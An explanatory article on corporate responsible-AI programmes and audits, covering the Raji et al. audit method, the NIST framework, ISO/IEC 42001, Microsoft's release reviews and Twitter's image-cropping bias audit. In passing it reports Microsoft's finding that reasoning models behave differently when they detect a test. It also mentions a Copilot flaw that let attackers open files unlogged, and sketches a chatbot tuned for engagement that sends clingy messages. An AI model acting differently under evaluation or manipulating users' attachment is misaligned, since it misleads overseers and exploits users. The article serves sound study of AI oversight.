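# Internal responsible-AI programmes and audits: what they cover and their limits

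## What responsible-AI programmes and audits are

A responsible-AI programme is the set of rules, staff, reviews and records a company uses to check its own AI systems for harm. Banks that use a model to score loan applications, firms that sell hiring software and laboratories that train chatbots may all run one. The harms include unequal error rates between groups of people, leaked personal data, false statements and dangerous advice. An audit is a structured check, within such a programme or alongside it, in which someone compares evidence about a system, or about how it was built, with a stated standard. Laws require some of this work in some places and for some uses, and companies decide how much of the rest to do.

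A company with a responsible-AI programme also has other goals for its systems. It may train a chatbot to give answers that users rate highly, and judge the team that runs it by how many people return each day. Even a thorough programme can leave those goals unchanged, so it matters both what the programme checks and whether its findings can change what the company rewards.

### The parts, in the order a product meets them

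Suppose a company wants its chatbot to message users, unprompted, the day after a conversation, for example to ask how a job interview went.

A responsible-AI programme starts with principles, which are short public statements of values, such as fairness, privacy and human control, that senior management adopts. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) cited a count of at least 63 initiatives that had issued such statements, along with the complaint that the statements are vague and offer little means of holding anyone to account. The usual remedy is a written standard that turns the principles into requirements a team can meet or fail. A central responsible-AI office normally drafts it with lawyers and engineers, as at Microsoft. For the follow-up message, a privacy principle might become a rule that users can switch the messages off and that the system never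 uses anything they said about their health.

The product team then writes an impact assessment, which describes the system's uses, the people it affects, its risks and its safeguards. In it, the team would have to consider the user who never got to the interview, the fourteen-year-old, and the person who shares a phone with a violent partner.

Engineers then test the system by measuring how often it fails, and a red team deliberately tries to make it behave badly. In its *AI RMF Core* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks companies to involve independent assessors, or at least internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. The company normally designs the tests itself. In August 2026, NIST released a draft four-stage method for building such custom tests, according to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice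 from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

A release review is a checkpoint where work stops until someone decides whether the product may launch. Some tests are launch-blocking, meaning that a failure stops the release. Others only inform the decision, which is usually made by an executive or a committee of executives. Some companies also consult an advisory board of experts, whose advice they need not follow. In June 2022 the directors of Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose board includes large technology companies, discussed how they handled these decisions. One company had chosen a company-wide ethics review instead of a single ethics team, according to Partnership on AI's *Supporting Corporate Responsibilities with Emerging AI Technologies*. Staff there reported sensitive uses, and the company then decided whether the project should continue. The directors also listed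 questions that a company should ask itself, including how it resolves a conflict between profit and fairness. They offered no general answer, though such a conflict is most likely to arise during a release review.

After launch comes monitoring. Engineers and support staff watch error rates, complaints and, in this case, how many people switch the messages off. Incident response is what happens when something goes wrong: a person with the authority to do so disables the feature, engineers look for the cause, and the company tells the people it has harmed. Practice here is still unsettled. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on the subject in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as work still to do. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence",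 the US government's new term for AI.)

Few companies put every system through all of this with equal rigour. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, suggests scaling the controls to the consequences of failure. In an example for its examiners, OCC (2026) says that a simple rules-based agent that can start a payment could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

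### Internal, commissioned and independent audits

People use the word "audit" for checks that deserve very different amounts of trust. Three questions separate them.

| | Who chooses the auditor? | Who sees the evidence? | Who may publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company, from employees who did not build the system | The auditors, who can often reach code, training data and staff | The company |
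| Commissioned audit | The company, which pays an outside firm | The firm, as far as the company and the contract allow | Usually the company, unless a law or the contract provides otherwise |
| Independent audit | A regulator, or researchers and journalists acting on their own account | The auditor, who often has only the system's outputs | The auditor |

Internal auditors have more access than outside auditors but less independence. Before launch, they can examine training data and unfinished models, which companies guard as trade secrets. Outside auditors often have to query the finished product, which may already have hurt someone by then. This is Raji and colleagues' main argument for internal audits. They also acknowledge how much outsiders have found from outputs alone. For example, one external audit of face-analysis systems exposed large gaps in error rates between darker-skinned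 women and lighter-skinned men.

The label "internal" is a poor guide to who conducted an audit. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) count an audit as internal even when an outside party conducts it on the company's behalf. This definition comes from their management standard, *Information technology* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001.

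### The internal audit method of Raji and colleagues

Current practice in internal AI auditing goes back largely to "Closing the AI Accountability Gap", a 2020 paper by Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. They borrowed failure analysis from aerospace, the design history file from medical devices, and the auditor's free access to people and records from finance. They wanted companies to check before launch whether their engineering met their declared principles, and warned that the work would be "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". NIST received the paper in August 2021 among the responses to its request for information, while it was preparing its own framework.

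Raji and colleagues illustrate the method's five stages with two invented projects at a consultancy. One client wants a smile detector to trigger a photo booth's camera, and the other wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse.

During **scoping**, the auditors establish what the system is for and whom it might harm, but barely examine the system itself. The product team provides a statement of its principles and a product requirements document. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use, drawing on independent experts and members of marginalised groups, and a social impact assessment that rates how severe the possible harms could be.

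In the **mapping** stage, the auditors work out who built what. They map the people involved (with a contact list) and the development process, and write an overview of the engineering. They review past design records and interview the engineers, partly to learn what the team's metrics leave out. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a systematic list of the ways a product could foreseeably fail. The smile detector could exclude autistic people, or people from cultures with different habits of smiling. A false alarm from the screening tool may break up a family, and a child may die if the tool misses a case.

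**Artifact collection.** The auditors use a checklist to see which documents the product team has and which are missing. The two most important are the datasheet, which records how people collected a dataset and what is in it, and the model card, which records a model's intended use and its performance for different groups. The auditors may be able to make the team write a missing document, or may write it themselves. The datasheet for the smile detector shows that more than three quarters of the faces in its training data belong to people aged 45 or under. These documents do not have a settled format yet. NIST was taking comments on draft templates until September 2026, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*.

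In the testing stage, the auditors try to provoke the failures on their list. They feed the smile detector images chosen to confuse it, and run the screening tool on varied family profiles to see whether it has learned biased associations with race or income. This stage produces the test results and a risk chart that ranks each danger by likelihood and severity.

**Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage and complete the risk analysis. They work with the engineers on a plan to fix the problems they found. They collect all the documents in a design history file and summarise them in a report for the company's leadership. The consultancy might go ahead with the smile detector after retraining it on more varied faces and making the automatic trigger an option that is off by default. It might delay or cancel the screening tool.

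The method leaves the company to decide which systems to audit and what counts as a pass, including how large a difference in error rates between groups is acceptable. The final report informs leadership but does not itself block a launch. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and that an audit can turn into reputation management. The auditors also measure a product against the company's own principles. If those principles don't cover an issue, such as how aggressively a product may be designed to bring users back, the auditors have little basis for objecting to it.

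### The NIST framework and the ISO/IEC certificate

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size that divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers standing arrangements, including policies, training, an inventory of AI systems, and named people accountable for decisions, with executives responsible for risk. "Map" means establishing one system's context, including its purpose, users, business value and the people it could harm. The organisation should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. "Measure" means testing and tracking the system before and after release, and NIST wants organisations to record both the risks they can measure and those they cannot. "Manage" means acting on the results. The organisation ranks its risks, then reduces, transfers, avoids or accepts each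 one, and keeps the means to shut a system down.

NIST says the four functions are not a checklist. An organisation may adopt some parts and leave out others, so readers learn little from a company's claim to "follow" the framework unless the company says which parts it uses. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and a revised version is in progress.

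ISO/IEC 42001 differs in that a company can be certified against it. Top management adopts an AI policy, and the company decides what the management system covers, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and establishes a process for impact assessments. It compares its controls with a reference list and may leave items out if it records why. Designated managers then approve whatever risk remains, so two certified companies can accept quite different risks.

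To certify a company, a body such as DQS audits it in two stages, issues the certificate and returns periodically to check. ISO/IEC class this as a third-party assessment, but by the three questions it is a commissioned audit, because the company picks and pays the certifier. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) still provides some safeguards. A certifier may not advise its client on AI management or conduct the client's internal audits. The client may declare source code or raw data too sensitive to show, but the certifier must then judge whether it can audit properly without them. If it cannot, the audit must wait until the client grants suitable access.

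An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence about an organisation and its procedures. ISO/IEC require it to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The certifier ERM CVS similarly warns customers in *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System* that the certificate shows a conforming management system was in place at the time of the audit, but does not guarantee any particular performance from the AI. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, focuses on individual systems and their safety as products, as AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains. A certified company may well have a sound procedure for assessing its chatbot's follow-up messages, but the messages could still be harmful.

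### Outputs, process and objective

A company can place a control at three points. An output control acts on what the system says or decides. For example, a filter might check each follow-up message before it goes out and block any that mentions an illness. A process control acts on how people develop and release the feature. It might prevent launch until the team has finished the impact assessment, the red team has reported and an executive has signed off. A control on the objective changes what the company trains the model for, or what it judges the team on.

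Suppose the company now runs an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. One version simply asks about the interview. The other adds that the chatbot has been thinking about the user and missed talking to them. More people come back after the second version, and the team ships it because managers judge the team by return visits, an engagement metric (a measure of how much people use a product). The filter has passed every message and the paperwork is complete. If the company then uses replies as a reward signal, the score that reinforcement learning uses to make some responses more likely than others, the model will tend to produce more of these clingy messages, all of which the filter allows.

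To change the team's objective, the company could stop counting visits that the messages themselves prompt and judge the team by whether users are glad, a month later, to have had the messages. Neither change would fully solve the problem, since a rating given a month later is still a form of user approval, and a team can learn to optimise for that too. The filter is worth having whatever the target, because a message that exposes someone's illness to a partner does harm regardless of why the company sent it.

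A process review can also change a product's objective. For example, an executive at a release review could refuse to approve the feature until the team adopts a different measure of success. The published frameworks offer some support for this. NIST asks organisations to document their goals for AI and define a system's business value, and ISO/IEC list incentives among the matters a company may consider when it examines its context. But a team can record "increase return visits" as its goal in an impact assessment, pass the review, and keep the same goal.

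## Microsoft's standard and release reviews

Microsoft trains AI models, sells cloud services on which other companies build AI products, and runs Copilot, a family of assistants for office workers and consumers. It applies one written standard to all of them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the third in an annual series, is the fullest public account of how it does so. Microsoft chose the report's figures and case studies, so the report is better evidence of how the programme works than of how effective it is.

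### The Standard and who enforces it

The Responsible AI Standard turns Microsoft's six AI principles into requirements for product teams. The principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft wrote the first version of the Standard in 2019 and published a revised one in 2022, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

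More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the latest version of Microsoft's standard, which the company calls "re-engineered". A Developer Chapter covers the AI that Microsoft makes, and a new Deployer Chapter covers other companies' AI applications when Microsoft offers them to its staff or the public. "Core" requirements apply to every model, platform service and application. Others apply only in particular scenarios, such as when a product is an agent (a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf). Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) gives the example of systems with strong hacking abilities, which face some of the company's most rigorous measures. Microsoft can revise these scenario requirements as new risks appear without rewriting the rest.

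Microsoft enforces the Standard through its ordinary management hierarchy. Each product group has "champions", employees who help their colleagues apply the Standard day to day. They work with division leads, who keep a corporate vice president informed. The vice presidents sit on the Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly under Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The programme's leaders also report regularly to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Outside the product groups, the Office of Responsible AI drafts policy and reviews the riskiest uses.

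The vice presidents on the Council come from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. They have the authority to make their divisions comply, but they also have products to ship. The Council meets four times a year, so it can't be deciding on each of thousands of launches. Microsoft doesn't say who has the final word on an ordinary release, or what happens when a product team and its reviewers disagree.

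### From a questionnaire to a release

A product team first answers a small set of factual questions about its system. Software uses the answers to send the team the requirements that fit the product's level of risk. Microsoft doesn't list the questions in either report, but in the 2025 report it mentions a group of them that screens for practices the EU's AI Act bans, such as social scoring. A team that misunderstands its own product, or describes it too narrowly, could receive too few requirements. Microsoft has added quality checks to guard against this, but it gives no figures for how often they catch mistakes.

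The next steps follow NIST's functions of mapping, measuring and managing risk, and Microsoft adds a release review. Its image generator MAI-Image-1, launched in autumn 2025, shows how these steps work together.

A team maps risks using a central catalogue of several dozen, including security, privacy and psychological harms. The MAI-Image-1 developers' main concerns were explicit violence, nudity and child safety. They first filtered the training data to make the model less likely to learn to generate such content.

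The team then tested the model without safety filters and found that hostile prompts could produce some harmful images. They switched on filters for both prompts and images, ran a set of adversarial prompts, and added detectors for the cases that still got through. After a further round on a public benchmark, they tested child safety separately and found that the model sometimes drew children when the prompt hadn't mentioned them, as with "people jumping on a trampoline". They made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless images.

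Microsoft describes the images that still got through as few and mostly ambiguous, but gives no rates. In its 2025 report, it did give rates for Phi-4, a small model that accepts speech. The model inferred sensitive attributes, such as personality or country of origin, from a speaker's voice in 27% of test prompts. Instructing it not to do so cut the rate to 0.4%. Outsiders can use figures like these to judge whether a safeguard works.

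Product teams run most of the tests themselves. Microsoft's central AI Red Team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025, so most of the products under review can't have had their own operation. Outside firms and government institutes also test some systems. Microsoft acknowledges weaknesses in the tests. Its researchers found that common red-teaming metrics, and using one AI system to grade another, can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety, and that reasoning models behave differently when they detect a test.

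Assessment teams reviewed the MAI-Image results and safeguards at each release checkpoint. Microsoft often releases a product to a small group first and then more widely, so that problems surface while it has few users. The company says its teams halt deployment of one product, a web agent that answers customers' questions about Microsoft's software, if the agent misses its quality bar. For most of the other products, it isn't clear whether a failed test would stop the release or only prompt discussion among the reviewers.

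After launch, engineers watch logs and user feedback, and the Microsoft Security Response Center investigates reported problems. The center received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. One investigation concerned a flaw, found by outside researchers, that let attackers use Copilot to open files without leaving a record in the central audit log. Microsoft searched 90 million entries in a separate set of logs, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it.

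This system works well for faults that someone can demonstrate and report. It is less likely to detect harm that develops slowly, such as a lonely person's growing dependence on a chatbot, because the person affected may not see anything wrong.

### Sensitive Uses reviews

Some products also need a Sensitive Uses review, run by a team in the Office of Responsible AI. The trigger is any foreseeable use, or misuse, that meets one of three criteria in Microsoft's rules:

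- It could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities. An example is a system that decides who gets priority for healthcare.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alarm in a factory might.
- It could restrict or undermine human rights. Cameras that analyse crowds in public spaces, for instance, could deter people from assembling.

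Psychological injury is on the list, which means that a companion-like chatbot could need a review even if every statement it makes is true.

The reviewers include engineers, lawyers and social scientists, and they usually set requirements beyond the Standard's baseline. Microsoft gives the example of Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The reviewers worried that a draft might not match the radiologist's findings. Microsoft therefore left the feature off by default, and a draft can't enter a patient's record until the radiologist approves it.

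Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page for other organisations, describes how the company escalates hard cases, though some of the committees it names belong to an older structure. A champion gathers the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and looks for a precedent. If there isn't one, the case goes to a working group on sensitive uses and can then go to Aether, a committee that advises senior leadership. Senior leaders decide novel, high-impact cases themselves.

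### How many, and how many refused

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft's staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for pre-release review, up from just over 1,300 in 2024. The Sensitive Uses team took more than 450 cases in the same twelve months, almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has handled since 2019. Of the 450 or so recent cases, over 30% involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers.

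Microsoft doesn't say how many of these cases it refused, delayed or sent back for changes. The larger figure, 2,500, is also hard to interpret because Microsoft describes it in one place as cases that teams submitted for guidance and in another as releases that it assessed. Readers can't tell how many of them reached users.

The trampoline and radiology case studies show that reviews change products, and the usual result seems to be a set of conditions followed by a staged launch. But every case study in the 2026 report concerns something that Microsoft went on to release or use, so they can't be used to estimate how often reviewers reject a product. A low number of rejections wouldn't prove that the reviews are weak, because the Standard bans some uses outright and teams may drop an idea early if they expect it to fail review. It would be more useful to know how often reviewers postponed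 a launch that the product team wanted to go ahead with.

Microsoft has described a few refusals elsewhere. The best known dates from 2019, when a California law enforcement agency asked for facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras, so that officers could compare the face of everyone they pulled over with a database of suspects. Claims Journal (2019) reported that Microsoft refused because the technology had been trained mostly on pictures of white men. It would have misidentified women and members of minorities more often, and police would have held more innocent people for questioning. Smith described the refusal in a talk where, according to GeekWire, he also said that Microsoft had stopped a city abroad from using the software on cameras in public spaces but was willing to supply it to an American prison.

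The training page appears to describe the California case, without naming the agency. A police customer had asked for identity checks at traffic stops, faster check-in at prisons, and checks on prisoners as they moved around inside. The working group decided each request separately. It rejected the traffic-stop checks as premature but allowed a trial of the two prison uses, on condition that people stayed in control, staff received training, and the customer came back to Microsoft before going any further. Smith had presented the traffic-stop decision as a refusal, but according to the training page, Microsoft explained its concerns and the customer "decided not to pursue that scenario". Even with good statistics, then, whether a case like this counted as refused or withdrawn might be a matter of judgement.

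In June 2020 Microsoft went further and said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law on it. Vanian (2020) reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition* that IBM and Amazon had announced their own restrictions earlier that week. The reviews contributed to Microsoft's decision, though they probably weren't the only influence. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, Microsoft credits the reviews with helping to form its view that the technology needed legislation.

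These decisions all limited what customers could do with Microsoft's technology, and none stopped Microsoft from launching its own consumer product. Blocking such a launch would be a harder test of the review process, because it would hurt colleagues who have targets to meet.

### Copilot Health, from risk to safeguard

Copilot Health is a section of Copilot where people can ask about their health and connect their medical records and data from wearable devices. People already ask Microsoft's consumer products more than 50 million health questions a day, and nearly one in five health conversations with Copilot involves someone assessing their own symptoms. The product went through a Sensitive Uses review because health is such a sensitive subject.

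One of the two main risks Microsoft names is that Copilot Health would base an answer on a poor source, such as an unknown person's blog. The team responded by favouring sources that meet a credibility framework published by the National Academy of Medicine. For more than 500 common conditions and treatments, the product also shows a card written by Harvard Health.

The second risk was that an answer could be accurate and still be wrong for the person asking. Microsoft's example is someone who mentions calf pain but not the long-haul flight they have just taken. Because the flight raises the chance of a blood clot, a general answer about sore muscles could be dangerous. So the team designed Copilot Health to ask follow-up questions, with the user's consent, about details such as how long a symptom has lasted and how bad it is.

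Clinical and safety experts helped design large automated tests. More than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, judged the answers for clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. Red teams looked for unusual failures. In May 2026 Microsoft opened the product to a selected group of US adults, the population it had studied beforehand.

Each safeguard here addresses a specific risk, and the second changes how the product conducts a conversation, which a filter on finished answers could not do. Microsoft reports how many clinicians took part, but not how often they found an answer unsafe, what rate it would have accepted, or how it judges the product's success. The measure of success matters particularly for the follow-up questions, because they make conversations longer. If the team treated longer conversations as a sign of success, it would have a reason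 to let the product keep asking questions after getting the information it needed.

### The Sensitive Interactions Policy

Other conversations are sensitive without being medical, such as when a user is lonely or has come to treat Copilot as a friend. Microsoft's new Sensitive Interactions Policy sets requirements for systems that hold open-ended conversations, remember their users and adapt to them over time. Product teams must use techniques to prevent "anthropomorphic behavior", which makes a system seem human. They must also set boundaries that help people avoid "emotional entanglement", with stronger protection for young people.

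Microsoft gives the terms of the policy in one short paragraph, which doesn't specify which behaviour counts as anthropomorphic. Presumably the policy allows a chatbot to say "I'm sorry to hear that", which is a little like a person, but forbids it from claiming to have missed the user, which is even more like a person. Where Microsoft draws the line would make a great difference to how Copilot talks.

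The policy constrains outputs. Microsoft's listed safeguards include standing instructions to the model, classifiers that detect harmful content, and set responses when a user mentions suicide or self-harm.

The policy also covers some design choices. Microsoft limits access by age, gives adolescents extra protection and offers parents controls through its Family Safety service. It is harder to tell whether the policy covers how Copilot sounds or what it remembers. Microsoft launched Copilot Voice in October 2024, before the policy existed, with the aim of making conversation more natural. The risks that Microsoft mentions from its review of that feature include imitating a real person's voice and reproducing other people's content. They don't include emotional attachment, though a natural voice can help make software seem human. Memory raises a similar issue. Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory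 feature went through a Sensitive Uses review, and the company's summary on its *Principles and approach* page emphasises privacy and security. Those are sensible priorities for an office tool, but a review of a consumer chatbot that remembers a user's divorce would also need to consider how memory affects the user's relationship with the chatbot.

There is no sign that the policy covers the metrics by which Microsoft judges Copilot. In the 2026 report, Microsoft doesn't disclose the consumer team's targets or mention any rule about which targets a team may adopt. In its transparency note for the consumer version of Copilot, it promises a more personalised AI and "an engaging experience". Two case studies of Microsoft's own use of AI count uptake among the benefits: 72% of its human resources advisers used one tool every month, and the customer-facing web agent increased product sign-ups.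 These results don't show how Microsoft measures consumer Copilot, but they do suggest that its managers treat use as good in itself, as managers at most software companies do.

Under the policy, reviewers would probably reject the clingier of the two follow-up messages in the previous section. But if the team still measured success by return visits, it could keep testing permitted messages until it found another that brought people back, perhaps one sent late in the evening, when they are most likely to be alone. Microsoft has added tests of "AI companionship" to its internal benchmarks, and could notice this by running those tests on each new version of a message. But it hasn't said whether a bad score would stop a change that made Copilot more popular.

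## Twitter's image-cropping audit and the authority of ethics teams

Outsiders can follow Twitter's audit of its photo-cropping software from the first complaint to the change in the product, which is rare for an internal audit. The auditors published their method, code and results, including some that embarrassed the company, and Twitter did roughly what they recommended. It is less clear how much their findings influenced that decision. The team that led the audit no longer existed eighteen months later.

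### How the software chose a crop

In 2018 Twitter began automatically cropping photographs in its timelines to make previews a consistent size and let people see more tweets at a glance. It based each crop on a model's predictions of saliency, or how strongly each part of an image draws the eye. It had trained the model on public eye-tracking data, which records where people look in a picture.

*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) describes how the software crops a picture. The software lays a grid of points over the picture, and the model gives each point a saliency score. If the left and right halves score almost the same, the software crops around the centre. Otherwise it finds the highest-scoring point and trims either the height or the width, keeping that point in the frame. It repeats this for every preview shape that phones and computers need.

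People, text and sharp contrasts tend to score highly. If two people stand far apart, the highest-scoring point will usually fall on one of them, and the other may be cropped out of the preview despite scoring only slightly lower. Yee and colleagues call this "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for picking the option with the highest value. Everyone who posts the same picture gets the same crop, so a small difference in scores can hide one person from a large audience.

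### From the complaints to the audit

In September 2020 Twitter users began posting pictures whose automatically cropped previews seemed to favour white faces. WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* described two of them. In a photo of a Zoom call, the preview showed a white man and left out his Black colleague. In a picture containing both Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, the preview showed McConnell. Examples like these can't establish how often the software favoured white faces, and when one user ran 92 trials with faces on a plain white background, it favoured the Black faces.

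Twitter had tested for bias before launch. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), its testers put two faces in one image, noted which face contained the point the cropping model scored highest, and did this 200 times for each pair of groups. They found no racial or gender bias. But with 200 trials, chance can move the result by about seven percentage points in either direction, so the test could easily have missed a modest preference.

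In the same post, dated 1 October 2020, Twitter admitted that it should have published the test and done more to anticipate harm. It promised to rely less on automatic cropping and to let people preview their pictures before posting.

The full audit came after that promise. Two of the auditors, Kyra Yee and Uthaipon Tantipongpipat, belonged to Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency, and Accountability team, known as META (unrelated to Facebook's parent company). Shubhanshu Mishra came from a research team that worked on Twitter's models for understanding tweets. Raji and colleagues had designed their audit method for use before launch, but by this point the cropping software had been running for more than two years.

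### The paired-image test

The auditors took photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They kept four groups large enough to compare: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. These groups had nearly 2,800 pictures in total. For each of the six pairings, the auditors drew one picture at random from each group, placed them side by side, and recorded which one contained the top point. They did this 10,000 times per pairing, which cut the margin of error to about one percentage point.

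Their standard was demographic parity, which requires a system to favour members of different groups at equal rates. Here it means that each group's picture should win half the time. Let *p(a)* be the share of trials that group *a* wins and *p(b)* the share that group *b* wins. The auditors define a disparate impact on group *a* as

*p(a) / p(b) ≤ 1 − ε*

where *ε* is the slack, or how large a gap the auditor will tolerate. The definition doesn't say how much slack is acceptable, so someone still has to decide that.

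Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported the main gaps between groups as differences from 50%. The table converts them into shares of trials and adds the most uneven pairing from the auditors' paper. The ratio is the losing group's share divided by the winning group's.

| Comparison | Chosen more often | Share of trials | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% | 0.72 |
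| White and Black people | White people | 54% | 0.85 |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% | 0.75 |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% | 0.92 |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% | 0.57 |

The users' suspicion about race was right on average, though the racial gap was much larger among women than among men. The largest overall preference was for women over men.

The auditors also ran the model on each picture separately and compared the top scores. Women still scored higher than men, but Black men now scored higher than white men, and the racial gap among women shrank. The racial preference therefore depended partly on combining the pictures. Yee and colleagues speculate that the cause is contrast, since most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. That would also fit the user's result on a white background. They didn't study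 whether the eye-tracking data was biased.

Some users had also complained of crops that centred on women's chests or legs. The auditors checked 100 pictures of women and 100 of men, all in a tall format likely to show the whole body. In each group, at most three crops missed the head, usually because the top point had landed on something like the number on a sports shirt.

### Why equal rates would not have settled the matter

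Yee and colleagues argued that the model would be the wrong tool even if every number in the table were 50%, because the meaning of a crop depends on things the model can't take into account. Cropping a dark-skinned person out of a picture of two software engineers is different from cropping the same person out of a picture of two criminals, but the test counts both in the same way. If the software centres on a shirt number and cuts off a woman's head, people scrolling past see only her body and can't know that the number was the reason.

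They also rejected the assumption that every picture has a best crop that eye-tracking can reveal. The person who posted it may have wanted to draw attention to something else.

The auditors compared several replacements. The software could pick a point at random, with higher-scoring points more likely to be chosen, but then the same picture might be cropped differently each time. It could average the high-scoring points, but the crop might then centre on the empty space between two people. Users could choose from a few suggested points or mark their own, though this would take some effort. Or Twitter could show the whole picture, although very long or wide ones would become too small to read. The auditors recommended replacing saliency-based cropping with a method that gave users control, and showing the full image wherever possible.

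Letting users choose the crop stops a single model from making that decision for everybody, and it leaves a person responsible for the result. It doesn't guarantee fair treatment, since people can crop out their colleagues too.

### What Twitter changed, and what happened to the team

In March 2021 Twitter began testing a version of its phone apps that showed ordinary photographs in full. It released this version to everyone in May, along with an accurate preview for people writing a tweet. Twitter published the audit on 19 May and concluded that how to crop an image "is a decision best made by people".

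The auditors assembled their photographs in November 2020, a month after Twitter had promised to rely less on the model, so the audit can't have caused that promise. The public complaints probably did. The auditors may have persuaded Twitter to go further than it first intended, but neither they nor the company has said so in their published accounts. Removing the automated decision altogether was a more thorough remedy than adjusting the model's outputs, but it didn't require Twitter to give up a business goal. The company said that users liked the larger photographs, and it didn't mention any loss of use or revenue.

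Twitter released the code too, and META's head, Rumman Chowdhury, launched a contest that invited outsiders to find bias in Twitter's algorithms. The researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock welcomed this openness but said that companies also need internal "bias and harms teams", according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Behind the scenes* (2021). Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, which drew on an interview with Chowdhury, praised the team's research but warned that any executive or board member could easily make a case against the team.

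Elon Musk took over Twitter in the autumn of 2022. VentureBeat reported that the company dismissed the entire META team in early November as part of mass layoffs. Gizmodo found posts by about half a dozen members who said they had been affected. Twitter had reportedly laid off its human rights team as well, and Amnesty International USA (2022) said it was "incredibly concerned".

Chowdhury later said that the team had been right to worry about the change of leadership. In remarks quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), she complained that people mistook scientific work for part of a "woke liberal agenda". The dismissals left nobody to carry out the next audit. Twitter cut many other jobs at the same time, however, so the dismissals don't prove that its new management objected to anything the auditors had found.

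Other companies made cuts in the following months. Recruiting News Network reported that the streaming service Twitch had laid off some of its responsible-AI staff and that Microsoft had cut a team working on ethics in AI products. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and went on to expand its reviews, so a programme doesn't always end when a company cuts an ethics team.

### What ethics staff can decide

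Public anger helped Twitter's auditors, and the company had already promised to change. Two interview studies give a better idea of how much authority such staff usually have.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is based on interviews with 26 AI ethics workers at eight US companies between February and July 2023. Three of the companies were mainly social media businesses. Neither sample can show how common a problem is, and product managers might well describe the same disputes differently. Still, the accounts in the two studies are very similar.

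Most of these workers had no product of their own and no power to make a product team submit to a review. They spent much of their time getting to know engineers and looking for teams that would let them help. One director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racially biased algorithms. The researchers also asked ten product managers whether they had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own company. Only one of the six who replied had heard of one.

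When product teams did ask for advice, they often asked late, after they had trained a model and set a launch date. By then there was rarely time to collect better data. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees therefore concentrated on fixes that a team could still apply at the end. Some late fixes were crude. One company introduced a blocklist before public demonstrations of new products, and it broke other systems.

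Ethics workers had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it, because measuring it doesn't delay a launch. A scientist brought in before a major release remembered being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." In another case, an ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive requests to a generative AI product, but the product team considered the feature a selling point and kept it, accepting stricter limits elsewhere. (In April 2025 OpenAI's managers likewise released an update to its GPT-4o model despite the doubts of some expert testers.) Some interviewees agreed with this division of labour. They saw their job as giving good information to a manager who also had to consider costs and benefits to users.

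Targets caused a more persistent conflict. Many companies judge their teams by a "North Star" metric, a single headline figure such as revenue or monthly users. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had interned at a company that depended on engagement, where he was supposed to measure whether the company should slow some activity on its platform to prevent harm. To persuade the company, he needed to show that it would lose more money by doing nothing than by acting, and he never saw evidence that strong. Another had been advised that getting the chief executive to adopt a North Star metric for ethics or fairness "would have just changed everything".

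Without such a metric, staff learned to present their work as something the company already wanted. One woman avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she had come to help them make a better product. Others appealed to the law, and one interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could overrule any number of unhappy executives. Public crises also gave ethics staff temporary power, which may help explain why the cropping audit went so smoothly.

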